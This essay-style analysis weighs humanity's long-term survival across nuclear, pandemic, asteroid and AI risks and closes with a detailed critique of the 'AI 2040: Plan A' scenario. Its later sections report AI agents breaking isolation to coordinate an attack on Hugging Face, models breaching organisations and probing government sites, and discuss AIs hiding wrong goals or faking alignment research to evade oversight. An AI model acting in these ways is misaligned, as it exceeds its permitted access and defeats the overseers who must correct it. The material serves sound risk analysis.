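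President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that would include China. American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva later that month, but TAG24's *US holds nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* quotes the Chinese ambassador as calling three-way talks neither fair nor realistic. China has about 620 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and about 4,400 in Russia's.

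Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The three countries had made much the same declaration with Britain and France in January 2022.

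In *The 700 Club*, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis (2026) suggests that the dialogue start with a pledge by the United States, Russia and China to each deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit. The United States had 659 and Russia had 540 in the last figures they exchanged, from September 2022. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it loads every launcher. None of them would have to give anything up, and satellites could do the counting, so China wouldn't have to accept inspectors.

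The proposal has most of what a transition account needs: named actors, a reason for each to agree and a way to catch cheating. But Lewis wants it only to allow time for talks. The pledge would limit launchers but not warheads, so China could still move towards equality with the other two.

The fall in arsenals since 1986 therefore greatly reduced a state risk, but it was not a transition to safety, because nothing prevents the arsenals from growing back. The agreements that limited the risk have since weakened. The nuclear-armed states all seem to intend to keep their weapons indefinitely. The United States expects to keep its new Sentinel missile in service until about 2075, well past 2060 and halfway to 2126.

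Shulman's idea would be a transition. States would sign binding treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems they had jointly built and inspected would enforce the treaties. Such a treaty might outlast the governments that signed it. But states would have to trust these systems with their survival, and as of 2026 the three largest nuclear powers have not agreed even to limit their launchers.

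### Could a nuclear winter kill everyone?

The earlier estimate of extinction risk from nuclear war depended on the share of wars that would kill everyone. Blast and radiation would kill huge numbers of people, but most countries would not be targets. The main way a war could threaten people everywhere is nuclear winter. If enough soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Rain would clear soot from the lower atmosphere much sooner.

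Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that they disagree about how much soot would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling. Some of them found that even with today's smaller arsenals, a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. Researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt that the cooling would be severe. Ross suspects that their institutions' interest in a strong nuclear posture has shaped these doubts, though he grants that many of the uncertainties are real.

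The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, doesn't settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than armed forces now have, and that countries would probably use about half of their arsenals. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. The greatest uncertainties are what would burn, how much soot it would give off, and how societies would respond. The review leaves out radioactive fallout.

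Even severe cooling would not necessarily cause human extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues, in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. More than a billion would still be alive. To kill everyone, the famine would also have to reach islands in the southern hemisphere and every community with fish, stored food or seed. On this evidence, an estimate that one in twenty nuclear wars would cause extinction looks too high, but nobody has shown that the share is as low as one in a thousand. A collapse without recovery might be more likely than extinction.

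Shulman's third development would help here. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes foods that could replace much of a lost harvest. ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after global disasters, is working on them. These foods might also help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. But the paper lists pilot-scale field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions as a next step, so countries outside the war cannot yet count on these foods.

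### Defences against engineered pandemics

Small groups may soon be able to make diseases more dangerous than any in nature. Defenders can't know in advance which disease to prepare for, so the most promising plan relies on measures that would work against almost any disease.

The first is early detection. Many cities test their sewage for particular viruses, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has tested volunteers at airports and wastewater from aircraft. To find a disease that nobody is looking for, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and notice when something new is becoming more common. Projects that do this are still small, so a quiet outbreak could spread widely before anyone detects it.

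Protective equipment matters most after a pandemic warning. Reusable respirators seal against the face and last for months, so they could keep people working in hospitals, power stations and the food supply. Ordinary masks ran out quickly during Covid-19. Governments still plan mainly for health workers, and the people who keep the water and electricity running would have much less protection.

Cleaner indoor air would slow any disease that people catch by breathing. Ventilation and filters remove germs from the air, and far-ultraviolet lamps can kill germs while people are in the room. In 2023 ASHRAE, an engineering society whose work many building codes follow, published a standard for controlling infectious particles in indoor air. Building owners don't have to follow it unless a government requires it. The lamps are on sale, but few buildings have them, and researchers are still studying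 their long-term effects.

The fourth measure, taken before an outbreak, is for companies that make DNA to order to check each order and who placed it. Many of the largest do this voluntarily. In 2024 the US government decided to make screening a condition of federal research money, but an executive order in May 2025 called for a new version of the policy within ninety days, and the deadline passed without one. Until every company has to screen, those that don't will have lower costs than those that do.

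Several weak defences can together stop an outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect three others, but cleaner air prevents half of those infections and respirators prevent half of the rest, each person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak dies away. In practice people would use both defences unevenly, and the disease could keep spreading wherever protection was poor.

Cleaner air is the easiest protection to fund because it also prevents colds and flu, which gives employers and schools a reason to pay for it every year. Stockpiled respirators bring no such benefit in a normal year, so governments may be tempted to let the stock run down.

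In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. With compulsory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on AI models, they expected the risk to fall back to 0.4%. If they are right, policies that governments already know how to adopt would undo almost all of the increase. However, an epidemic of that size is far from extinction, and the estimates are a poor guide to the worst cases.

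### How Clancy models a time of perils for biology

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether faster science is worth having if it also brings these dangers sooner. He uses "time of perils" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean the period that begins once biology has advanced enough for small groups to cause engineered pandemics. From then on, everyone has an extra chance, d, of dying in one each year. Nuclear war and hostile AI are not part of d.

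He introduces the model with a parent who could pause science for a year. Without the pause, the time of perils begins on the day the child is born. With it, the danger arrives a year later. The extra year of danger puts two lives at risk, the child's and that of the grandchild who would never be born, so its cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefit of a year's science goes to the grandchild, whose lifetime welfare rises by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The two sides balance when

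2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which makes d about 0.19% a year. If the danger is greater than that, the parent should choose the pause. In Clancy's more detailed models, the balance comes at 0.12% to 0.15%.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast existential risks. Half were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and half were experts. He derives a d of about 0.002% a year from the superforecasters' answers and about 0.04% from the experts'. Both are well below the break-even level, so the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger if only deaths are counted.

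The answer is less clear when the risk of extinction is included. Clancy estimates that, once the time of perils has begun, the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 625,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 4,375 based on the experts'. A pause is worthwhile if the future beyond the present era is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's current welfare on the experts' figure, or about 20,000 to 90,000 years on the superforecasters' figure.

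The table applies the same two rates to the three claims about humanity's future. The danger is set to start now and never change, because this is a test of the rates, not a forecast.

| Period | Chance of extinction at the superforecasters' rate | Chance of extinction at the experts' rate |
|---|---|---|
| To 2060 | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| To 2126 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 0.2% | 20% |
| 100,000 years | 15% | Almost 100% |

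Neither rate weakens the nearer claims much. Unless the danger later falls, the indefinite claim depends almost entirely on which rate is used.

Clancy thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right, partly because people who were better at predicting what others would say also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. He also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. AI has no obvious connection to natural disasters such as volcanic eruptions, yet the third of participants who worried most about AI put the chance of a natural disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the third who worried least.

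His last reason is an older study in which experts forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. These are fair reasons to lean towards the lower figure, but a single attack is very little evidence, and people can understand their opponents well and still be wrong about the world. Only 14 of the tournament's experts specialised in biosecurity. The two groups' figures differ by more than a hundredfold, which is a reason not to trust either very much.

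Both groups expect the danger to rise and then fall. The experts' forecasts imply that, if nothing else transforms or destroys the world first, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity will rise from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters' figures rise only from 0.04% to 0.06%, then fall to 0.05%. Clancy calls similar changes in the tournament's figures weak evidence, because they are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

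He suggests that the fall occurred because scientists move towards health threats when the threats become obvious. American spending on infectious disease research jumped after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. Participants in the tournament also thought that an engineered pandemic that humanity survives was much more likely than one that kills everybody, so a survivable one would probably come first and serve as a warning.

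If defences improve in this way, faster science could shorten the time of perils by bringing its end forward as well as its beginning. This depends on the warning coming first and on people keeping up the effort afterwards, which they may not do. It also doesn't determine how far the risk would fall. Even the experts' later figure of 0.13% a year would mean about a 12% chance of such a pandemic each century.

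Most of Clancy's model doesn't rely on this mechanism. It assumes each year has a fixed chance of bringing a new era, perhaps through transformative AI, in which past trends no longer apply. The time of perils ends in the model because he built an ending into it, so the model isn't evidence that the real one will end. He also thinks pausing might come too late, because the necessary discoveries may already be published and need only technology that makes them easier to use. In that case, only defence would help.

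### Asteroids, volcanoes and the climate

The account of safety from asteroids is the most complete of those considered here. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Shulman cites the American tracking programme as a success. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, though fewer than half of those over 140 metres. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Congress pays for much of the work, and the results last because astronomers can predict most of these orbits for decades ahead. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to guard against because astronomers may not spot them until shortly before they arrive.

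This success removes only a small part of the total risk, because asteroids large enough to threaten everyone were already very rare, but it shows what a complete account of safety looks like. Nobody can yet prevent a supervolcanic eruption, so protection from one depends on food and on the recovery of supply chains.

Climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which would do great harm but leave most of the Earth habitable. Climate change threatens human survival mainly by making other disasters more likely or harder to recover from. Failed harvests reduce food reserves, and countries under strain may fight over water or refuse to cooperate in a pandemic.

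An estimate should count these effects under the risks they increase. If warming made nuclear war a tenth more likely, a yearly chance of 1.2% would become about 1.3%. Counting that war again under climate change would overstate the total risk.

### What a settlement in space would guard against

A settlement protects the species only if it can survive without Earth. It would have to make its own air, food, medicines and spare parts, and have enough people to sustain its population. A base that needs a supply ship every two years would fail soon after a disaster on Earth stopped the deliveries.

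A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would guard against an asteroid impact, a supervolcano, a nuclear winter or a collapse of civilisation on Earth. It would probably survive a natural pandemic, because the months-long journey would act as a quarantine. It would offer much less protection against people who deliberately carried a disease there, or against a hostile superintelligence, which could send machines or take over the settlement's computers. A war might also reach both planets.

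Thorstad objects to relying on settlement because of these gaps. Settlement could also come too late. If self-sufficiency takes two hundred years and the risk until then is one in six per century, humanity has only a 69% chance of getting that far without a catastrophe. After almost any disaster, Earth would still have air, water and soil, so well-stocked refuges here could provide much of the same protection sooner and for less money.

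The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further in *Dark Skies* (2020), arguing that settling space would make humanity less safe. Rockets that carry people can also carry weapons, and anyone able to move asteroids could aim one at a planet. Settlements would diverge politically and perhaps biologically, with no common government to keep the peace. Rulers who controlled a settlement's air supply would have unusual power over its residents.

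A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* replies that distant groups are less likely to die from the same cause. If Earth and Mars each had an independent 1% chance of losing everyone in a given century, both would lose everyone in the same century only once in 10,000 centuries on average. But if there were also a 0.1% chance of something that kills everyone on both planets, the total risk would be about 0.11%, nearly all of it from the shared danger.

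Thorstad and Deudney are describing that shared danger. More settlements would not remove it, and if Deudney is right, they would increase it. Settlements around other stars would be harder to destroy together, since even light takes years to travel between them. They might greatly strengthen the indefinite claim, but they will almost certainly come too late to affect the other two claims.

### If new dangers keep arriving

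Every account so far starts from a danger that people have already identified. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what happens if inventors keep discovering new ones. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and people do not know how to put a ball back once they have drawn it.

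Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.

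Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require rare materials and large factories, but physicists had no guarantee of that beforehand. If one person had been able to make a bomb at home, the world would have had to stop every attempt. Other black balls might tempt states to strike first, or reward millions of people for small actions that together ruin the planet. Another kind might destroy civilisation before anyone knew it was dangerous.

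The first case would be demanding. Suppose a million people can use such a weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That averages one attempt a year. If police stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of disaster would still be about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. To keep the chance over a century below 10%, they would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, making sure that few people have destructive motives, preventive policing and effective global governance. He doubts that the first two can do enough on their own. The last two would be more general, since close surveillance could stop individuals and global governance could stop states. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device that records what they do, and officials step in when they see preparations for destruction.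 He argues that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, these powers have an important benefit that people should weigh against the harm. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that such a system would be worth its dangers.

A world government could become the permanent tyranny that Ord calls a world in chains. If it could monitor everyone, it could stop a mass murderer, but also any opposition. So a defender of this remedy has to show that it reduces the risk of devastation more than it raises the risk of such a tyranny. The transition is also hard to imagine. States that won't accept each other's weapons inspectors would have to accept a common authority, perhaps before any disaster had convinced them that they needed one.

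Restricting dangerous technology would be less drastic, but it is hard to separate from useful technology. Clancy cites a 1955 article by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that helpful and harmful techniques lie too close together to keep apart for long. Von Neumann thought secrecy might work for about five years. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable now if they let defences arrive before the weapons. Developing defences first doesn't require stopping science altogether.

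Another objection is that the urn is a poor model of research, because inventors choose what to work on and some inventions protect against the dangers of others. Clean air and good respirators would help against diseases that nobody has thought of yet. But such protection covers one family of threats, and the next black ball might belong to a different one. We can infer little from past survival about how many black balls are left.

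Even if the hypothesis is true, extinction is not certain. Bostrom counts as devastation either the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. Humanity could survive either one, perhaps several times. That is reassuring for the 2060 claim and probably for the 2126 claim. The indefinite claim also requires an explanation of what stops the draws or makes them harmless. Shulman's seventh development is one answer, and it amounts to Bostrom's policing and global governance with AI systems doing the enforcement.

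## Working through one full account of the AI transition

An AI system that enforces treaties can protect people only if they have already survived the creation of AI that powerful. One of the most detailed accounts of how they might do so is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes the transition almost year by year, with named actors, dates and motives. The group expects superintelligence long before 2060 with or without its plan. If that is right, even the 2060 claim depends on how this transition goes.

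### A recommendation in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, whereas the group's *AI 2027* (2025) was a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, introduce an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write both scenarios. They recall that *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A starts from a similar world, where superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing and in 2040 if they follow the plan.

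The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote a little of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the story's main rule is to give the American government unusual foresight and have it make only good decisions. Everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart the United States when they have reason to. The story therefore can't be evidence that an American government will act this well, but at best it is evidence about what would follow if one did.

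The authors wrote their policy as a story because they wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. Alexander adds that people can't regulate AI sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for, and that governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. He also sees Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, or looser rules to compete with China, people can ask whether that would lead to a better outcome than Plan A.

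Detail is useful here because it makes a plan easier to criticize. It can also make a story feel more probable than it is, even though each added step is another thing that could go wrong. If each of the seven steps below had an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the chance of all seven working would be about 21%.

| Step | Date in the scenario | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
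| The US and China agree to regulate AI jointly | Late 2020s | Both governments prefer a tie to a race |
| They control new chips and locate existing ones | By about 2030 | Very little computing power stays hidden |
| They inspect each other's data centres | By about 2030 | Inspectors can tell what the chips are doing |
| They raise the permitted level of AI together | Early 2030s | Training doesn't become too cheap to police |
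| They pause at the level of the best human experts | Mid-2030s | People can contain AIs that capable |
| AIs do most of the alignment research | Mid-2030s to 2040 | People can tell sound research from sabotage |
| AIs receive limited powers, then become superintelligent | 2040 | Alignment has really worked |

### Getting two governments to agree

In the scenario, several alarming advances convince Washington that it has lost control of events. Its analysts warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will overtake it, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. Rodriguez and Cox place that decision in 2028 or 2029.

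One reader of the group's announcement objects that this assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's views, including that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from China policy. Most politicians now treat AI and China as separate subjects, and the reader suspects that superintelligence sounds absurd to an ordinary presidential candidate. A commenter on an EA Forum thread, *AI 2040*, also doubts that the scenario will persuade policymakers, because much of it is too strange.

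The authors assume the political will exists. Kokotajlo has since described an easier beginning, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. He argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who largely build on American progress. His early measures include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting research to perhaps 20% of a company's computing power. The United States could take these steps without Beijing's consent, but only if its government were willing to go first.

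According to Alexander, the authors spent a lot of time on why China would agree. Chinese leaders would share some American fears about disruption and loss of control, and they would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. Kokotajlo adds a reason for the leading country to hold back. He thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers, whereas nuclear weapons almost never threaten the country that owns them.

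A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread points out a gap in this reasoning. The scenario treats the American president, Congress and company heads as having separate interests, but treats China as a single actor. Ordinary Chinese people would become much richer under the deal, but Xi Jinping and his circle would lose power over them, so it is unclear why the leaders who have to sign it would do so.

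According to the reply in the thread, the alternative is worse for Chinese leaders too. If the United States builds superintelligence first, they could lose everything, possibly including their lives, and they have too few chips to catch up in time. Anyone who believes this has a strong motive, but according to the same reply, neither government yet sees AI as more than an important economic and military technology. The scenario therefore requires both Chinese and American leaders to change their minds about AI.

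The reader who doubted the politics also thinks the authors overlooked a likely response, a US government takeover of the AI companies. In the reader's view, a government that believed in superintelligence would be very unlikely to leave it in private hands. There are US precedents for nationalisation, and the Defense Production Act lets presidents direct private industry. The companies are also unpopular, and the candidate with the simplest solution might win.

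In Plan A, the existing companies keep training and selling AIs, each government regulates its own companies, and everyone can check on everyone else. Kokotajlo wants AI spread widely partly because he fears that a few chief executives, or a single president, could control an army of AI geniuses. Nationalisation would bring about that concentration of power. It could also make the research much harder to inspect, since governments usually keep weapons work secret, though chips would be no harder to count.

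### Finding and inspecting the chips

The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and a few factories make them. Alexander says all of them are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Under the plan, these firms sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check the sales.

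Existing chips are a little harder to locate. Most are in data centres that cover large sites and use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through customer records. By one estimate, this would locate about 98.5% of existing chips.

Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other side install equipment that monitors how the chips are used. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. The cost is trivial by the industry's standards, but the delay matters because Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. A government that waited for a crisis before ordering the equipment might get it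 too late. To allow for this delay, the agreement starts with a temporary shutdown.

The authors imagine a secret Chinese project that uses the 1.5% of chips nobody finds and has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the start of 2029 the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, and roughly half of them are doing AI research. The 1.5% and 500,000 figures are consistent if China owns about a sixth of the world total, or 33 million. The secret project would have one two-hundredth of the computing power used openly for research, and the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

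One commenter was baffled that the secret project would need over ten years to reach superintelligence. When the deal takes full effect in 2030, the open projects are only about a year away from it, and the plan requires them to publish their research. The authors answered that computing power drives progress, and that the plan deliberately gets its progress from more chips rather than better methods so that a secret project has less to copy.

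They also expect reliable lie detectors to exist before 2040, which would make them very confident that no secret project existed. One of the authors gives such detectors about a two-in-three chance in this scenario. Without the detectors, they still think someone would very likely discover a project of this size, but are less sure.

A critic who would prefer a stricter plan worries less about secret projects than the authors do. He puts the chance that spies would uncover one above 70%, and believes most chips wear out after about five years. If so, a hidden stock with no replacements would mostly be gone within the decade. Hidden chips are a serious weakness mainly if the world also learns to do more with fewer chips.

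### If training gets cheaper

Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, and that the secret project can use all of them. After about seven and a half years, its 500,000 chips could do as much research as the 100 million chips in use for research did in 2029. If each halving takes two years, the project would need about fifteen years to reach that point. The faster rate would defeat a plan that runs to 2040, but the slower rate would not.

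Plan A's critics disagree about what to do. One wants to stop researchers from sharing their discoveries, because somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. Plan A instead proposes "total research transparency," under which companies have to publish how they train their models, though they keep the models themselves private.

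The authors argue that companies will invest less in new methods if they can't profit from keeping them secret. Openness also lets outsiders see what values a company is putting into its AIs. Secrecy would also be dangerous. Another participant points out that if only American and Chinese officials knew of an extremely efficient method, each government could run it without the other finding out.

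But companies would still gain something by moving first, and the authors seem to accept that openness won't slow research enough. One commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, said on a podcast that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

The critic who worries less about secret projects imagines a scenario in which an Indian company publishes a paper about data that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and some academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern for fish near an ocean data centre. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Two months later there are signs that the new AIs are more inclined to scheme, and the president has to find time to call other world leaders about it.

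He doubts that regulators could slow new methods by more than a factor of two. That might be enough, since in the example above it would stretch seven and a half years to fifteen. But if methods would otherwise improve threefold each year, halving the speed of progress would stretch about five years to only about ten, which leaves no margin before 2040. Another participant thinks that around 90% of the progress in methods helps only with very large amounts of computing power. If so, a secret project couldn't use most of those improvements, and the authors' decade would look much safer. Measurements of past progress could help settle this, so it is one of the better parts of the plan to test.

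### How long the treaty has to last

Even if delay makes AI safer, the authors would not wait fifty years, mainly because they fear the agreement would collapse first. Alexander cites New START and its predecessor, which together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. The longer the AI agreement runs, the more time secret projects have and the cheaper training becomes. Alexander would also accept some extra risk from AI to get its help sooner against nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

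The plan requires the treaty to last about ten years. If the chance of collapse were 5% a year, the treaty would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 28% chance of lasting twenty-five. At 2% a year, its chance of lasting ten years would be 82%. These rates are only illustrations, but they show why the plan is to use the time quickly.

They also try to limit the damage if the deal collapses. If chips kept accumulating during the deal and it then failed, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The authors therefore want governments to destroy the data centres built since the signing if the agreement breaks down. They would put many of these in places such as Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if necessary. This would remove the new hardware, but ten years of published research would remain available. One commenter says a collapse might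 leave dozens of laboratories able to build superintelligence where there had been one or two.

The critic with the Indian example would go further and dismantle advanced chip factories and their equipment. He thinks restarting the race would then take ten to twenty years, which would give diplomats time to revive a failed deal. He expects the world to become more peaceful and democratic over a century, as Europe has since 1926.

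One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would be worth far more if the world had given up the rest of its chips. The disagreement depends on whether the world is likely to get better or worse at handling AI while it waits, and neither side has much evidence about that.

### Rising together, then stopping

In the early 2030s the two countries start raising the permitted level of AI together, at the same rate. Other countries join the deal and get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. The American and Chinese economies also have to grow at similar rates. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's after ten years, and China would have a strong reason to leave the deal.

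The pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AIs can outperform the best human experts, but daily life would still be changing a great deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by 2036–37, and everyone lives on a dividend from the AI economy. A commenter argues that most people don't want to live like this and that money wouldn't make up for it. He would stop AI at roughly its 2026 abilities and let society absorb them over fifty to a hundred years. Kokotajlo expects people to be very well off, but he also expects old political factions to fall apart. A treaty that depends on two governments staying committed under pressure would have to survive that political upheaval.

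During the pause the AIs work on alignment. People can't yet trust them, so the plan relies on containing them securely, which the authors think would work for AIs at this level but not for a superintelligence.

Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't fix problems as they appear, as OpenAI presumably will after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He answered that the worst failures may not appear. A capable AI with the wrong goals could realise this about itself and hide it until it no longer needed to, and by then nobody could correct it. He also expects that developers will have to stop and retrain a system from scratch several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that a decade of purely human research would be enough.

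The AIs are supposed to make up the difference. A billion of them working at a hundred times human speed would do 100 billion years of research in every calendar year, and Kokotajlo finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years if they are already honest. Deceptive AIs could produce just as much research, and people would have to read it at human speed. The first task is therefore to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do alignment research without faking it, and all later work depends on how well people can check that this has succeeded.

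Another commenter finds it hard to believe that people could live among millions of human-level AIs for ten years and still get to choose whether to hand over power. The authors replied that if containment doesn't work at expert level, governments should pause at a lower level where it does. They added that if alignment takes longer than expected, governments can extend the pause, indefinitely if necessary.

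Each remedy is a sensible answer to its own problem, but the two make each other worse. Less capable AIs do research more slowly, which lengthens the pause and gives the treaty more time to fail. At the illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, extending the agreement from ten years to twenty would cut its chance of survival from 60% to 36%.

### The handover

Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments would give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. This is the final say over a few things that could end civilisation, such as launching nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders would continue to make ordinary policy, but if one of them staged a coup and tried to use the missiles, an AI would refuse to launch them.

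The authors want this because most of the dangers of waiting, such as treaty-breaking and nuclear war, come from people. AIs that reliably prevented these would remove much of the need to hurry. In the scenario, the AIs start on superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is just for the sake of the story. If the AIs advised waiting until 2100, he thinks people should wait. The handover could therefore come before 2060 and superintelligence after 2126, and the two nearer claims would then depend on whether people had judged the first AIs correctly.

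It is unclear how sure "very sure" is. Kokotajlo's point about hidden failures applies most strongly here, because a mistake discovered before the handover might still be correctable, while one discovered afterwards might not be. A commenter also asked where the AIs would get the philosophical ability to settle questions such as what counts as suffering. One of the authors replied that it may not come by default, and that he wished he and his co-authors had thought about it more carefully.

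Some people in the industry reject this step entirely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a 22 November 2026 essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. He wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that it is hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Plan A's answer is that aligned AIs would choose to leave policy to humans. A later section discusses whether such a future would still be a human one.

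### The authors' own odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did happen. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows this plan and avoids catastrophe. There is an 80% to 95% chance that the world doesn't follow the plan, so the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe also depends on how dangerous the other paths are. Kokotajlo thinks overall that people will not solve these problems in time.

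Both numbers are judgements rather than calculations from the chances of the separate steps. The 15% comes from someone who helped design the plan and would have fixed the weaknesses he could see. But he is hardly an optimist by temperament, and his figure is close to the one-in-six risk that Ord gives for the whole century. Plan A supports an argument for survival by showing that a fairly complete path can be written down, but it doesn't justify expecting the world to take that path.

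### How its opening compares with 2026

The plan opens with frightening AI incidents, a government that concludes it has lost control, and a deal with China. The incidents had begun by December 2026.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that models from Anthropic, another leading AI company, had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests.

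OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused training, which is evidence that a company will give up some speed after a scare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and no rival had to do the same, so these pauses fall far short of the verified slowdown that Plan A needs.

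Washington's response was gentler than the one in the scenario. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes the accord as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could become useful if a later government made them compulsory. For now, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA, which is nearly the opposite of what Plan A's president believes.

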